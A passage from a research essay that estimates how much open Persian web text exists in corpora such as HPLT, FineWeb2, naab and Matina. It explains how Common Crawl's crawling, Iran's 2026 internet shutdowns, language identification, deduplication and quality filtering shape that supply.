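HPLT v2 probably holds a good deal of Persian text that naab, Matina and FineWeb2 all lack, because Burchell and colleagues used crawls by the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of old web pages, as well as Common Crawl. Common Crawl supplied about 60 percent of the final text across the whole collection, but Persian is one of the few languages for which the Internet Archive supplied more.

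The 88.6 billion Persian words in HPLT v2 still include repeated text. Burchell and colleagues removed near-duplicates only within each crawl, so a page that two crawlers saved in different years could appear twice. For HPLT 3.0, Oepen and colleagues removed them across all crawls for every language except English, Russian and Chinese, and the average share of unique segments (lines or paragraphs that occur only once) rose from 52 to 73 percent. If Persian was typical, about half of its segments in HPLT v2 were repeats, and removing them could leave as few as 46 billion words. That is probably too low, because the segments that repeat most are likely to be short ones such as menus. The amount of usable text is smaller still, because some of it is of poor quality. A fluent reader who checked 200 of the Persian documents found that a quarter looked unnatural, a label that covered things like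 keyword lists and leftover menus.

HPLT 3.0 also used almost five times as much raw Common Crawl data, which would increase the Persian total while the stricter deduplication reduced it.

### Persian beside English and Basque

HPLT v2 is especially useful for comparing languages because the same team processed and counted the text in every language the same way.

| Language | Words | Documents |
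|---|---|---|
| English | 2,862 billion | 4,389 million |
| Iranian Persian | 88.6 billion | 90.5 million |
| Turkish | 51.7 billion | 116.6 million |
| Arabic | 48.1 billion | 82.7 million |
| Finnish | 18.5 billion | 34.8 million |
| Dari | 1.8 billion | 2.8 million |
| Basque | 0.8 billion | 2.0 million |
| Tajik | 0.6 billion | 1.3 million |
| Somali | 0.4 billion | 1.0 million |
| Amharic | 0.2 billion | 0.3 million |

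Persian has more words of open text than Turkish, although Turkish has about twice as many web pages. Persian's word count is higher partly because Turkish often uses one word where Persian uses several. Measured in characters, Persian's lead falls to 17 percent.

In Burchell and colleagues' uniform count, Persian has 4.8 times as many words as Finnish and 2.9 times as many characters, whereas the two languages looked level when the counts came from two different teams. Finnish still has more text per speaker, with about 3,700 words against about 1,400 per native speaker of Iranian Persian. That is a lead of 2.7 to one in words, or about 4.4 to one in characters, which is much less than thirteen to one.

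There is far more open text in English than in Persian, but the size of the gap depends on the collection. In HPLT v2, English has 32 times as many words as Persian and 48 times as many documents. In Hugging Face's collections the ratio is about 400 to one, with 24 billion documents in the English FineWeb and 58.8 million Persian documents in FineWeb2. Much of that difference may come from repeats, because Hugging Face removed duplicates from the English text only within each crawl, and a page that stays online for years can appear in dozens of crawls. The 16 trillion English tokens in HPLT 3.0 may also include repeats, because Oepen and colleagues left English out of the wider deduplication to save computation, while Persian went through it. Based on Common Crawl's language shares from July 2026, English has about 58 times as many web pages as Persian.

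HPLT v2 contains 114 times as many Persian words as Basque words. Even the larger HPLT 3.0 contains about 5,000 times as many English tokens as Basque tokens.

### Step 2 in 2022 and now

Sabouri and colleagues acknowledge that a large cleaned Farsi collection already existed when they wrote, the 70 GB Persian NLP bundle, which anyone could download. The Persian parts of OSCAR and of mC4, a 107-language collection that Google made from Common Crawl, were public too. Their complaint was partly that none of the Farsi collections they name was in Hugging Face's dataset library, from which a researcher can load a corpus with a line or two of code. That is an obstacle for a student with a slow connection and no experience of cleaning text, but it is a smaller problem than a lack of text.

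By the standard of English at the time, however, Farsi had no "huge" open corpus. The Pile, an English corpus from 2020, was 825 GiB. At about six bytes per word, that is very roughly 150 billion words, ten times as many as naab and perhaps twenty times as many as the Persian NLP bundle. So step 2 was true in 2022 if the comparison is with English, but misleading if a reader took it to mean that Farsi had no large open corpus at all.

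For general web text, step 2 is no longer true. FineWeb2 alone has 2.7 times as many Persian words as naab, and its Persian portion is still growing. Version 2.0.1 had 51.0 million Persian documents, according to *Apertus* (2025), a report on a Swiss open language model. The later version described in the *FineWeb2* paper has 58.8 million.

A group that wants only the best pages has much less to work with. The Apertus team kept the top 10 percent or the top third of documents for 20 languages it classed as high-resource, including Persian. *FineWeb2-HQ*, a selection of high-quality pages made by the Swiss university EPFL, has 5.11 million Persian documents, almost exactly a tenth of the number in FineWeb2 version 2.0.1. If they are of average length, they hold about 3.4 billion words, less than a quarter as many as naab. The amount of open Persian text ranges from a few billion words to nearly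 90 billion, depending on how strict the collector is about quality and duplicates.

Many other languages are still short of text itself, so packaging the existing text better would not fix the shortage. Amharic has 196 million words in HPLT v2 before deduplication across crawls, about one seventy-fifth as many as the Persian corpus naab. Somali has about twice as many as Amharic.

### Which kinds of Persian remain thin

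News is the easiest Persian text to collect, and several corpora are built from it. Sketch Engine's *Persian Trends corpus*, which takes articles from news feeds, had more than 770 million words in October 2026 and grows by about 5 million a week. Mozilla Data Collective's *RFE/RL Persian News Text Corpus* gathers articles from Radio Farda, the Persian service of the American-funded broadcaster Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty. Hosseinbeigi and colleagues complain that naab and MirasText also consist largely of news.

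Literary collections are much smaller. Mozilla Data Collective's *Persian Literature Corpus by Najwai Sukhan* has 20 files and 1.26 million tokens, about as many words as Persian Trends gains in two days. Matina has 2.8 billion tokens from about 17,500 books, a count estimated from its average document length. Ganjoor, another source that Hosseinbeigi and colleagues list, has classical verse by 12 poets.

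Open Persian corpora contain little conversational text, even though Iranian social media is large. LSCP and Telegram together make up about 2.5 percent of naab, though AGP adds an unknown amount of informal writing. Social media make up 2.9 percent of Matina, whose team collected posts from Twitter, Telegram and the Iranian messaging app Eitaa but kept only 1.6 percent of them after removing duplicates and messages with little content. HPLT v2 has less conversational text than its size implies because its makers set their software to leave out readers' comments. All of these corpora draw on public writing and, for good reason, exclude private messages, where people write most freely.

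Open Persian text on medicine and law is mainly scholarship. Matina's 3.5 billion tokens of academic papers probably include research in both fields, which would help a model with terminology. But academic papers are very different from everyday documents such as nurses' notes and leases, and Mortazavi and colleagues found little Persian text of that kind.

Regional varieties of Persian have the least open text. Dari has about 40 percent as many speakers as Iranian Persian but, in HPLT v2, about 2 percent as many words. Some Dari text may be mislabeled as Iranian Persian. For HPLT 3.0, Oepen and colleagues gave their language detector extra Dari examples. Tajik has only 0.6 billion words, even though its Cyrillic script makes it easy to tell apart from Iranian Persian.

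## Why much Persian writing never reaches public web archives

Common Crawl supplied most of the text in naab and Matina and all of the Persian in FineWeb2. Persian writing that its crawler misses is therefore unlikely to appear in an open corpus, though HPLT gets some of it from the Internet Archive. Much Persian writing is lost this way, before anyone cleans or filters the data.

A crawler is a program that fetches web pages and follows their links to find more. Suppose Ali, from the example sentence, writes a page about his old school in Shiraz. For a crawler to collect it, he has to publish it on a site that allows crawlers and answers requests from abroad. The crawler also has to find the page and choose it over billions of others.

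### Messaging apps, logins and paper

A Persian writer might post on Telegram instead of a website. Sabouri and colleagues describe the app as widely used in Iran, and they wanted its everyday Farsi for their corpus, naab. They listed channels, which are feeds that anyone can follow, on subjects such as sport, news, jokes and films. These channels supplied only 0.9 GB of naab's 129 GB. Their paragraphs average about 15 words, compared with 573 in the Persian NLP part of naab.

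The 0.9 GB shows how little of the Persian writing on Telegram had reached the largest open Farsi corpus of 2022. It doesn't measure how much Persian there is on Telegram, because the amount depends on which channels the team picked.

Common Crawl collects very little informal writing of this kind. In lecture slides titled *Common Crawl*, Nagel (2023), one of the organisation's engineers, gives social media as an example of the large parts of the web that its archives lack. The main reason is that Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner tells crawlers which pages to leave alone. Nagel's example is the German newspaper *Die Zeit*, whose file tells crawlers to skip its comment threads. Such rules keep out repeated pages and personal information, along with a lot of informal writing.

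The rules also keep the crawler from seeing links on the pages it may not fetch. If Ali's friends recommend his piece only on social media, the crawler has no link to follow. This probably matters a good deal in Iran. Payande's *Censorship and Sanctions Impacting Iran's Internet, Report* cites a 2023 estimate that at least 64 percent of Iranian internet users reached blocked foreign social media through VPNs, services that route a connection through another country. People who go to that trouble probably share many of their links there.

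Someone has to scan Persian writing on paper and convert the images to text before a corpus can include it. For language models, the most regrettable loss is probably informal Persian written for the public.

### Sites closed to visitors from abroad

Some Iranian websites are closed to visitors from abroad, which hinders crawlers in the United States. According to a Tehran E-Commerce Association report summarized by Payande for the Internet Society, which uses data from April to December 2023, about 600 Iranian sites were closed in this way, including 57 of the top 100 e-government sites. Iran's better-known filtering of foreign websites does not hinder these crawlers, because it restricts what people in Iran can read.

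A site blocks foreign visitors by looking up the country of each visitor's IP address, the number that identifies a connection. Common Crawl works from a data centre in Northern Virginia and, according to Nagel, does not use residential proxies, which would make its requests appear to come from someone's home. An Iranian site that admits only Iranian addresses will therefore block it.

The research company Exovera lists eight such sites with the date of the last working archived copy it found of each. Six of these copies date from April to November 2022, including those of the parliament (September), the central bank (August) and the communications ministry (November). Archives copy sites only occasionally, so each site may have closed some time after its last copy.

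Six hundred sites are few compared with the roughly 100,000 domains ending in .ir, Iran's country code, that appeared in Common Crawl's March 2025 crawl, but official sites tend to be large. In the same crawl, the average American .gov domain had 470 pages, while the average domain of any kind had 62. If the closed Iranian sites were as large as the .gov ones, they would add about 280,000 pages per crawl, or just under 3 percent of the .ir total. This very rough estimate suggests that geoblocking reduces the volume of Persian corpora only slightly. The greater loss is of the laws, rulings and official forms that parliaments, courts and ministries publish, which are scarce elsewhere.

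### The shutdowns of 2026

The Iranian government cut most of the country's network off from the outside world for nearly four months of 2026. *Insights into an Iranian Internet Shutdown*, by Anonymous, Niere and colleagues, dates the two shutdowns from 8 January to 1 February and from 28 February to 25 May. The first came during protests, and the second began when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. An earlier shutdown, in June 2025, lasted a week and left Iran's domestic network working, but the 2026 disruption reached that network too.

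In *Iran's internet has collapsed twice this year. Here's what we measured*, Heywood and Martins (2026) report how many Iranian internet addresses could still be reached. Their company, IPinfo, sends a short test message to addresses around the world every week and counts the replies. In the week of 5 January, the number of Iranian addresses that replied fell to about 0.5 percent of the previous week's level. It was almost back to normal by the week of 26 January, then fell to about 0.6 percent in the week of 23 February. By mid-April it had reached only 1.1 percent of its peak.

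The big losses were on the networks that connect homes and phones, which host few websites, so this does not mean that 99 percent of Iranian websites vanished. Shiraz University, Shahrood University of Technology and the domestic cloud company Noyan Abr Arvan all replied to test messages at or above their earlier levels. A reply does not prove that a server would also deliver a web page, but sites on those networks had a better chance than most. If Ali's page was on a server at Shiraz University, the crawler could probably still have fetched it. If it was on a foreign server, the crawler could have fetched it, but Ali would have struggled to update it.

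The dates below show which Common Crawl crawls the spring shutdown affected. They come from *February 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) and the matching notices for March through June.

| Crawl | Dates in 2026 | Pages, all languages | Iran's international connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 6–19 February | 2.10 billion | Partly restored |
| March | 5–17 March | 1.97 billion | Shut down |
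| April | 10–23 April | 2.19 billion | Shut down |
| May | 8–21 May | 2.16 billion | Shut down |
| June | 2–18 June | 2.10 billion | Partly restored |

Three crawls in a row fell entirely within one shutdown. The February crawl fell between the two shutdowns, when most addresses replied again but traffic was still well below normal. By 28 May, two days after the connection began to return, international traffic was about 60 percent of its level before 8 January, according to Filter.Watch's *The Illusion of Reconnection* (2026).

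### Whether Persian's share of the web fell

Common Crawl counts languages and country codes in every crawl. Comparing the number of .ir pages in the March, April and May crawls with the number in February and June would directly measure the shutdown's effect. The total page counts in the table are not enough to measure it. March has the lowest total, but April and May were back at the usual level while the shutdown continued. There are also too few .ir pages to change the total much. There were 10.3 million in March 2025, so losing all of them would shrink a crawl of 2.1 billion pages by about half a percent.

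Common Crawl's figures by continent also don't show whether the spring shutdown affected how many Iranian pages it archived. Pages on Asian country-code domains rose from 8.45 percent of the archive in 2025 to 8.89 percent in the 2026 crawls up to March. But .ir made up less than 5 percent of the Asian pages, and only one of those 2026 crawls fell within the shutdown.

The clearest series over time is W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026), which covers websites instead of pages. Persian's share of sites was 1.2 percent from January to June 2025, 1.1 percent from July 2025 to 1 January 2026, and 1.0 percent on 18 January 2026. By July 2026 it was about 0.9 percent. Allowing for rounding, Persian lost between a sixth and a third of its share in a year and a half.

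The timing of the decline only partly matches the shutdowns. Persian's share had already slipped by July 2025, after a one-week shutdown, and then held steady for six months. The 1.0 percent reading came ten days into the January shutdown, which suggests a link, but the change could be as small as a few hundredths of a point. The effect of a shutdown on this series also depends on how W3Techs treats sites its survey can't reach. Persian's share could have fallen without any shutdown if Iranian businesses closed their sites or other languages gained sites faster. The W3Techs figures support, at most, the claim that the shutdowns may have sped up a decline that was already under way.

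Permanent loss of pages matters more to a corpus than any monthly dip. Common Crawl (2026) explains that its crawler revisits pages less and less often if they seldom change, so any one crawl leaves out most of what the archive already holds. If Ali's page survived the spring, a later crawl could pick it up, and an earlier one may already have done so. Text that someone posted and deleted between March and May is probably lost, along with the pages of businesses that closed. DW's *Iran turns internet back on, but old restrictions remain* (2026) mentions small online shops, many of them run by women, that the blackout destroyed.

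The mix of text probably changed too, because the crawler could still reach Persian sites hosted in Europe or North America. A corpus built only from the March, April and May crawls would therefore lean towards Persian published abroad, with more text from exile news organisations and less from Iranian shops, schools and local papers.

### How the crawler chooses pages

Most Iranian sites are reachable from abroad in normal times, but the crawler can't fetch every page. In 2023, Nagel put an average monthly crawl at 3 billion pages, with links to more than 25 billion different addresses. Even if a crawl of that size had fetched only those addresses, it could have covered at most about one in eight.

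Common Crawl starts each month from a list of known addresses, called seeds. In the crawl Nagel describes, about 4 billion seeds were links sampled from the previous crawl. About 1.5 billion were new links that a quick preliminary crawl found from the homepages of 40 million sites. Another 4 billion came from sitemaps, files in which sites list their own pages. Common Crawl then cut the list to 4 billion pages and successfully fetched about 3 billion.

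Common Crawl limits how many pages it takes from each domain, meaning a registered name and everything under it. In 2022 the limit was 35 million pages for the top domains and 1,000 for domains ranked below 64 millionth or not seen before. Limits for the domains in between fell on a logarithmic scale. Allison (2024), in *URL seeds?*, asked on Common Crawl's mailing list how the selection worked, and Nagel replied that the method was still the same apart from minor changes to weights and thresholds.

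A domain's rank depends on its harmonic centrality, which Common Crawl calculates from a map of the links between domains. For a site *v*, it is

*H*(*v*) = Σ 1 / *d*(*u*, *v*)

The sum runs over every other site *u*, and *d*(*u*, *v*) is the smallest number of links needed to get from *u* to *v*. A site that links directly to *v* adds 1 to the score, a site two links away adds 1/2, and a site three links away adds 1/3. A site with no path to *v* adds nothing.

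Suppose 100 sites link to the website of Ali's school, and another 1,000 sites are two links away. The school's score is 100 × 1 + 1,000 × ½ = 600. A second school with 100 direct links but only 100 sites two links away scores 100 × 1 + 100 × ½ = 150, because the sites that link to it are less well connected.

In its early years, Common Crawl used PageRank instead. PageRank gives each site a portion of the scores of the sites that link to it, so spammers can raise a site's score by building thousands of sites that link to one another. Harmonic centrality is harder to manipulate this way, and Common Crawl has used it to guide the crawl since 2017.

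### Why links within one language count for less

The sum behaves differently on the real web, which is far larger than the school examples. Common Crawl's map from its June, July and August 2026 crawls has 119.7 million domains. Suppose half of them, about 60 million, can reach a given site through links. Most will be several steps away, and there are so many of them that their distance determines nearly the whole score.

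Two sites with 100 direct links each can have different scores. If some of the links to the first come from places that the whole web links to, such as a large encyclopedia, and most of the 60 million domains are three steps away, its score is about 20 million. If the links to the second all come from Persian sites that other Persian sites link to, and most of the domains are four steps away, its score is about 15 million.

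More Persian links would hardly help the second site. If all 100,000 .ir domains in the March 2025 crawl linked to it directly, and the rest of the web stayed four steps away, it would gain about 75,000 points, or half a percent. A single link from a site that the whole web links to could bring the other domains one step closer and add 5 million points. The rule is not based on language, but it favours sites with links from the most connected part of the web, much of which is in English. A Persian site that quotes, serves and gets its links from other Persian sites will therefore tend to rank lower than an equally popular English one.

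A low rank affects large sites most. The site of Ali's school, with 200 pages, fits within the smallest budget. With a budget of 1,000 pages, any one crawl would miss 98 percent of the discussions on a local forum that had 50,000. Nagel also lists a limit on subdomains, the separate addresses under one name that blogging services often give their writers. The limit was 500,000 for the highest-ranked domains and six for the lowest-ranked, so a crawl could miss most of the writers on a poorly ranked Persian blogging service.

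In March 2025, Common Crawl took more pages from the average .ir domain than from the average domain elsewhere, which suggests that this penalty is not large for Iranian sites in general.

| Domains ending in | Pages | Domains | Pages per domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| .ir (Iran) | 10.3 million | 100,248 | 102 |
| .ru (Russia) | 119.2 million | 1,189,697 | 100 |
| .tr (Turkey) | 9.2 million | 109,044 | 84 |
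| .com | 1,193.0 million | 21,895,738 | 54 |
| .de (Germany) | 103.1 million | 2,194,106 | 47 |
| All domains | 2,740.8 million | 44,557,974 | 62 |

The average .ir domain supplied two thirds more pages than the average domain overall, and more than twice as many as the average German one, which suggests that crawl budgets were not limiting Iranian sites across the board. The ranking method could still put them at a disadvantage. Iranian sites might be larger, so the crawler could be taking a smaller fraction of each, and the average leaves out domains the crawler never found. Losses are most likely among big forums and blogging services with few foreign links, and small sites that nobody outside Iran links to.

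Common Crawl may also miss Persian text because Persian is more common among popular sites. W3Techs (2025) found Persian on 1.1 percent of all websites in December 2025 but on 3.2 percent of the top 1,000. A crawler that prioritized sites by readership would probably spend more of its time on Persian, but Common Crawl follows links. Highly ranked domains also tend to be underrepresented because the crawler avoids overloading their servers, according to the notes to Common Crawl's statistics on Hugging Face.

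Some smaller crawler settings also reduce the archive's share of Persian. The crawler requests pages in English, so an Iranian university with a site in two languages may send it the English version. Multilingual sites can also redirect it to English because it has an American IP address. Nagel adds that distance matters, since the crawler favours sites that respond quickly. An average page from a .ir site took 1.9 seconds to fetch, compared with 1.0 seconds for one from a .com site. The crawler also waits longer and longer between requests to a site that keeps failing. Iran's unstable connections after May 2026 may therefore have reduced the number of pages it captured, even from sites that were back online.

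The shutdown may have had a longer effect by lowering the rank of Iranian sites. According to Nagel, Common Crawl builds its map of links from three monthly crawls and uses the map to guide the next three. One of the 2026 maps covers March, April and May, which all fell within the spring shutdown. If the crawler could not fetch an Iranian site in those months, none of that site's links entered the map, and the sites it linked to lost some or all of their score. An Iranian site that depended on such links could have come out of the shutdown with a lower rank and a smaller crawl budget for the summer, even if nobody intended this. The page counts for .ir from June 2026 onwards would show how large the effect was.

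### Donated addresses and the Arabic trial

Common Crawl has tried to correct for some of this. Some of its older notices describe adding a random sample of 2 million addresses of pages in 130 languages, about 15,000 per language if it divided them evenly. In December 2024, it acknowledged that its data had always been biased towards English and asked speakers of other languages to send in the addresses of sites they knew, which it adds to its seed list (Common Crawl, 2024). *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers* (Vaughan, 2025) reports that by September 2025, 67 people had made 266 contributions and the seed list had gained over 4,700 addresses. The 42 lists that still needed a native speaker's check did not include a Persian one, which could mean that a Persian speaker had already checked it or that nobody had written one.

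The largest donation of domains to Common Crawl so far is Arabic. Common Crawl's *Turning 30,000 Arabic Domains Into a Better Crawl* (2026) describes how the Qatar Computing Research Institute gave it 30,000 domains and how it decided which to keep. Ten native speakers from across the Arab world had each judged 3,000 domains, reading 20 articles from each. They rated each domain as high, medium or low quality, or marked it for discarding if it was pornographic, hateful or not in Arabic. Expert linguists rechecked a tenth of each person's work and sent it back if agreement fell below 90 percent. The job took about four months, or around 35 domains per person per working day.

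OpenAI's GPT-4o also judged the sampled pages. It usually agreed with the human judges on the best and worst domains, accepting 95.7 percent of those they rated high and rejecting 93.6 percent of those they marked for discarding. It was much less reliable on the domains in between, rejecting 28.9 percent of those they rated medium but only 23.4 percent of those they rated low.

Common Crawl dropped every domain that the people or the model had rejected, that the people had rated low, or for which the model had produced no topics. It preferred losing some good sites to sending the crawler to bad ones. This left 19,001 domains, and Common Crawl found 8,772 of them in its March, April and May 2026 crawls. Its software could no longer detect any Arabic on 801 of those, and removing them from the full list left 18,200 domains.

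The trial shows that a small team can sort tens of thousands of sites in a few months, with a language model helping on the clear cases. It is not yet clear whether the archive will gain any Arabic as a result. Common Crawl expects an increase "over time" as its crawler explores from the new seeds, but it had published no before-and-after count when it announced the list in July 2026.

The gain may be modest. The institute extracted its list from 80 earlier Common Crawl archives, so the crawler had already visited every domain on it. The other 10,229 domains that passed the quality check did not appear in any of the three recent crawls, and they stayed on the list. The donation could bring back a lot of Arabic if the crawler had been missing live sites, but it will bring back very little if most of them have shut down. A seed also helps the crawler find a site without necessarily raising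 its rank, so a donated forum near the bottom of the ranking might still have only about 1,000 pages collected per crawl.

There appears to be no Persian list on the scale of the Arabic one. The closest is a Library of Congress collection (2021), which archives selected sites from Iran, Afghanistan and Tajikistan and so captures several varieties of Persian. Its librarians choose sites about subjects such as politics, education, religion and art for future scholars, but their choices would also make good seeds for a crawler. Hosseinbeigi and colleagues must also have had a list of Persian websites when they ran their own crawl for Matina. Sending such lists to Common Crawl would take far less work than four months of judging, although someone would still have to check which sites are still online after 2026.

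## What is lost when web pages are turned into a corpus

Suppose the crawler has fetched Ali's page about his old school in Shiraz. The saved file is code, with the story surrounded by a menu, an advertisement and a list of other posts. Before the story can join a corpus, a series of programs has to extract the text, identify its language, check whether it is a copy of another page and decide whether it is good enough to keep. Persian projects usually also standardize letters that people type in more than one way. Any of these steps can lose or damage the story.

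HPLT 3.0 and FineWeb2, the largest recent open collections with Persian text, take much the same route.

| Step | HPLT 3.0 | FineWeb2 |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | Trafilatura with tuned settings | Trafilatura, after blocking a list of adult sites |
| Language identification | OpenLID-v2: about 190 languages, one cut-off for all | GlotLID: about 1,900 languages, a cut-off for each |
| Removal of copies | Across all crawls, except in English, Russian and Chinese | Across all crawls |
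| Quality filtering | A score for each page; the release has levels 5 to 10 | Rules with limits set separately for each language |

### Pulling the text out of the page

Trafilatura is an open-source program that tries to separate the main text of a page from its menus, advertisements and footers. It relies mainly on the structure of the page's code, so it should handle a Persian page about as well as an English one with the same structure. Strict settings may remove a paragraph of the article along with an advertisement, while loose settings can leave the Persian for "Home, About us, Contact" joined to the article's first sentence. Oepen and colleagues tuned the settings for HPLT 3.0 to get clean text, which slowed processing and lost some passages.

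Very long pages lose their endings even earlier, during the crawl. Common Crawl kept only the first mebibyte of each file until March 2025 and has kept the first five since, according to a note on its blog post *CommonLID* (2026). At naab's average of 8.6 bytes per word, a mebibyte holds about 120,000 words of Persian, so the old limit would have cut off very little besides novels posted on a single page.

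Text-recognition software makes many more mistakes on scanned Persian than on scanned English. Persian letters join up, and several differ only in their dots, as ب, پ and ت do. When Hosseinbeigi and colleagues collected academic papers for the Matina corpus, cleaning removed only 2 percent of the PDFs that already contained text but nearly half of those that were images of pages. They discarded a scanned paper if more than 5 percent of its words were missing from their vocabulary, or if more than ten of its words were longer than 15 characters, which suggested that the software had run words together.

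### How a program decides that a page is Persian

Most large pipelines use classifiers of a type called fastText, which are fast enough for billions of pages. Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLID-v3*, describe how these work. In training, the classifier learns a list of numbers for each word and for each short run of letters. To classify a page, it adds up the lists for everything on the page, which gives a single list, *h*. It then multiplies *h* by a set of weights *w* for each language to get a raw score, and converts the raw scores into shares that add up to 1. The share for language *k* is

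*p*(*k*) = exp(*w*ₖ · *h*) / Σⱼ exp(*w*ⱼ · *h*)

where the sum runs over all the languages that the classifier knows. The letters پ and گ, which standard Arabic lacks, would raise the raw score for Persian and lower the one for Arabic.

Closely related varieties can cause a page to be dropped because they split the shares between them. Suppose Ali's story gets raw scores of 8 for Iranian Persian, 8 for Dari and 3 for Arabic, with every other language far behind. The shares are then 49.8, 49.8 and 0.3 percent. HPLT 3.0 keeps only pages whose top label reaches 50 percent, so it would drop the story even though the two Persian labels together have more than 99 percent. If the raw score for Iranian Persian were 8.2, its share would be 55 percent and HPLT 3.0 would keep the story.

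A language classifier could plausibly find a page equally likely to be Iranian Persian or Dari, because the two have the same script, nearly the same grammar and most of their words in common. A writer in Kabul may use *maktab* for school and *pohantun* for university where an Iranian writer would use *madrese* and *dāneshgāh*, but many pages contain no such distinguishing words. Names can also mislead a classifier, since an article about Kabul in a Tehran newspaper may mention many Afghan names.

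Fedorova and colleagues report high confusion between the two varieties in standard tests. They did not analyse those errors individually, but they did for Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian, which are about as close to one another. In about a fifth of the mislabelled parliamentary speeches they examined, nothing in the text clearly marked the language, and even a native speaker would have struggled to identify it. In another fifth, shared words outweighed a spelling difference that any reader would have noticed.

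When a classifier confuses two varieties of a language, the smaller variety's corpus suffers far more. HPLT v2 had 32 documents labelled Iranian Persian for every one labelled Dari. Suppose a classifier sorts 32,000 Iranian pages and 1,000 Dari pages, and labels 98 percent of the Iranian pages and 90 percent of the Dari pages correctly. The Dari collection would then hold 900 Dari pages and 640 Iranian ones, so about 42 percent of it would be in the wrong variety. The 100 misplaced Dari pages would make up only 0.3 percent of the Iranian collection. Fedorova and colleagues cite an extreme case from 2020 in which a classifier had a median score of 98 percent on test data, but only 5 percent of the text in the median corpus it built from the web was in the right language.

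The new classifier, OpenLID-v3, has a single Farsi label for both varieties. That should keep pages like Ali's, whose combined share would be over 99 percent, from being discarded. But anyone who wants Dari has to separate it by other means.

Tajik is written in Cyrillic, so it avoids this confusion, but it may be confused with Uzbek. In HPLT 3.0, 46 percent of the Tajik documents come from Uzbek (.uz) addresses and only 15 percent from Tajik (.tj) ones. The documents from Uzbek addresses may be genuine Tajik, since many Tajik speakers live in Uzbekistan, or they may be mislabeled Uzbek written in Cyrillic.

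*FineWeb2* sets a separate cut-off for each language, the minimum confidence the language classifier must have in a page to keep it. Earlier collections used one cut-off for all languages, 70 percent in mC4 and 50 percent in CC-100. The FineWeb2 team trained small models on text selected with different cut-offs and found that Arabic and Russian did best above 80 percent, but Swahili did best at about 30 percent, which already removed almost 65 percent of the Swahili pages. Their final rule takes the median confidence for a language's pages, subtracts one standard deviation, and keeps the result between 30 and 90 percent.

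Under this rule, a language whose pages have a median share of 95 percent and a standard deviation of 10 points gets a cut-off of 85 percent. A language with a close relative, whose pages have a median share of 60 percent and a standard deviation of 15 points, gets a cut-off of 45 percent. mC4's cut-off of 70 percent would have discarded more than half of the second language's pages.

### Classifiers on real web text

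Researchers usually test language classifiers on clean, carefully translated sentences. To test them on web text, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) created *CommonLID* by asking more than eighty volunteers to mark the lines written in their own languages on pages from Common Crawl and a related collection. The dataset has 373,230 labelled lines in 109 language varieties, including 19,318 lines in Persian.

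They ran eight classifiers on this and five other test sets. The figures below are F1 scores, averaged over the languages each classifier covers. An F1 score combines the share of a language's lines that the classifier finds with the share of its labels for that language that are right.

| Classifier | Clean translated sentences | CommonLID web lines |
|---|---|---|
| GlotLID (FineWeb2) | 96.5 | 68.6 |
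| OpenLID-v2 (HPLT 3.0) | 90.4 | 68.0 |
| CLD2, an older Google program | 87.8 | 79.3 |

No classifier scored above 75 on all six test sets. GPT-5, a large language model OpenAI released in 2025, scored slightly below GlotLID on the 76 languages that nearly all the classifiers cover, and far below it on African languages. Much stronger models have come out since.

The drop from the first column to the second overstates the risk to a Persian page for two reasons. The test sets cover different languages, and CommonLID has many that are hard for any classifier. The volunteers also labelled single lines, averaging 215 characters, while the corpus builders classify whole documents, which give a classifier much more text to work with. However, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues found their pages with existing classifiers. Text that those classifiers fail to recognize at all had little chance of reaching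 a volunteer, so the test may miss the worst failures.

CommonLID has one Persian class and none for Dari, so it can't measure how often classifiers confuse the two. It is more useful for showing which kinds of text classifiers get wrong. One of Common Crawl's examples is a French blog with the greeting "cOuCoU ToUs lE MoNdE", which a classifier marked as not being language. Fedorova and colleagues saw the same tendency in their Balkan speeches, where colloquial, run-on sentences were most likely to get that label. Informal writing can therefore drop out of a corpus before anyone has judged its quality.

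### Removing copies

Both pipelines find copies with a method called MinHash. FineWeb2's version breaks each document into runs of five words and computes a short fingerprint from them, 14 groups of eight numbers. If two documents match on every number in any one group, the program treats them as copies and keeps one. Suppose a fraction *s* of all the different five-word runs in two documents occur in both. Each number then matches with probability *s*, and the chance that the program pairs the documents is

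1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴

Two documents that share half their runs of text have a 5 percent chance of being counted as one. The chance rises to 56 percent when they share 70 percent and to 92 percent when they share 80 percent. A news report that two Iranian agencies publish under different headlines would almost certainly count as one document, which is what most users of a corpus want.

FineWeb2 also recorded how many copies each surviving page had. In French and most other languages checked, its quality rules rejected a larger share of the pages that had appeared only once, and of those that had appeared a great many times, than of those in between. FineWeb2 therefore lets developers repeat pages from the middle group up to ten times in training.

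Hosseinbeigi and colleagues added a step for Persian social media, where many posts differ only in the day's price of gold, silver or a cryptocurrency. They removed all numbers and dates before comparing posts, then restored them in the posts they kept. This step would have damaged their copy of WikiShia, an online encyclopedia of Shia Islam with many nearly identical entries for different days of the calendar, so they kept its dates and removed only pages that were at least 98 percent alike.

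### Judging quality

Quality filters are mostly simple rules based on measures such as average word length, the share of lines that end in punctuation, or how often the same words recur. Limits set for English work poorly for other languages, since German words are longer than English ones and Chinese words much shorter. The FineWeb2 team tried several ways to adapt the limits and trained 207 small models to compare them. For one group of rules, they set the limit to reject a tenth of the language's Wikipedia. For another, they set it to reject the same fraction of that Wikipedia as the English limit removes in English.

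This is much fairer to Persian than English limits would be. It also makes encyclopedia writing the norm, and a chatty blog post is further from that norm than a news report is.

FineWeb2 also requires each document to contain at least two stopwords, the very common words that hold sentences together. Here is a formal sentence, followed by the way Ali might type it to a friend:

کتاب‌های علی در مدرسه است.
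*Ketābhāye Ali dar madrese ast.*
"Ali's books are at school."

کتابای علی تو مدرسه‌س
*Ketābāye Ali tu madresas.*

The formal version contains two words found on almost any list of Persian stopwords, *dar* ("in" or "at") and *ast* ("is"). The informal version uses *tu* instead of *dar*, and "is" is written as a single letter at the end of "school", so it might contain no listed stopwords. A longer informal post would almost certainly pass because it would include *va* ("and") and *be* ("to"), so the rule mainly affects very short texts.

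The filters that Hosseinbeigi and colleagues wrote for Matina are tougher on informal writing. They removed web documents with fewer than 30 words or with more than half their lines under 15 words. For the Persian text they took from CulturaX, they also removed documents with more than 2.5 percent of their words outside a set vocabulary. If that vocabulary came from formal writing, the filter would remove a 100-word post containing three spellings like *ketābāye*. They report in their main text that they lost nearly 70 percent of the CulturaX documents, which conflicts with a caption in which every source except social media keeps at least 56 percent.

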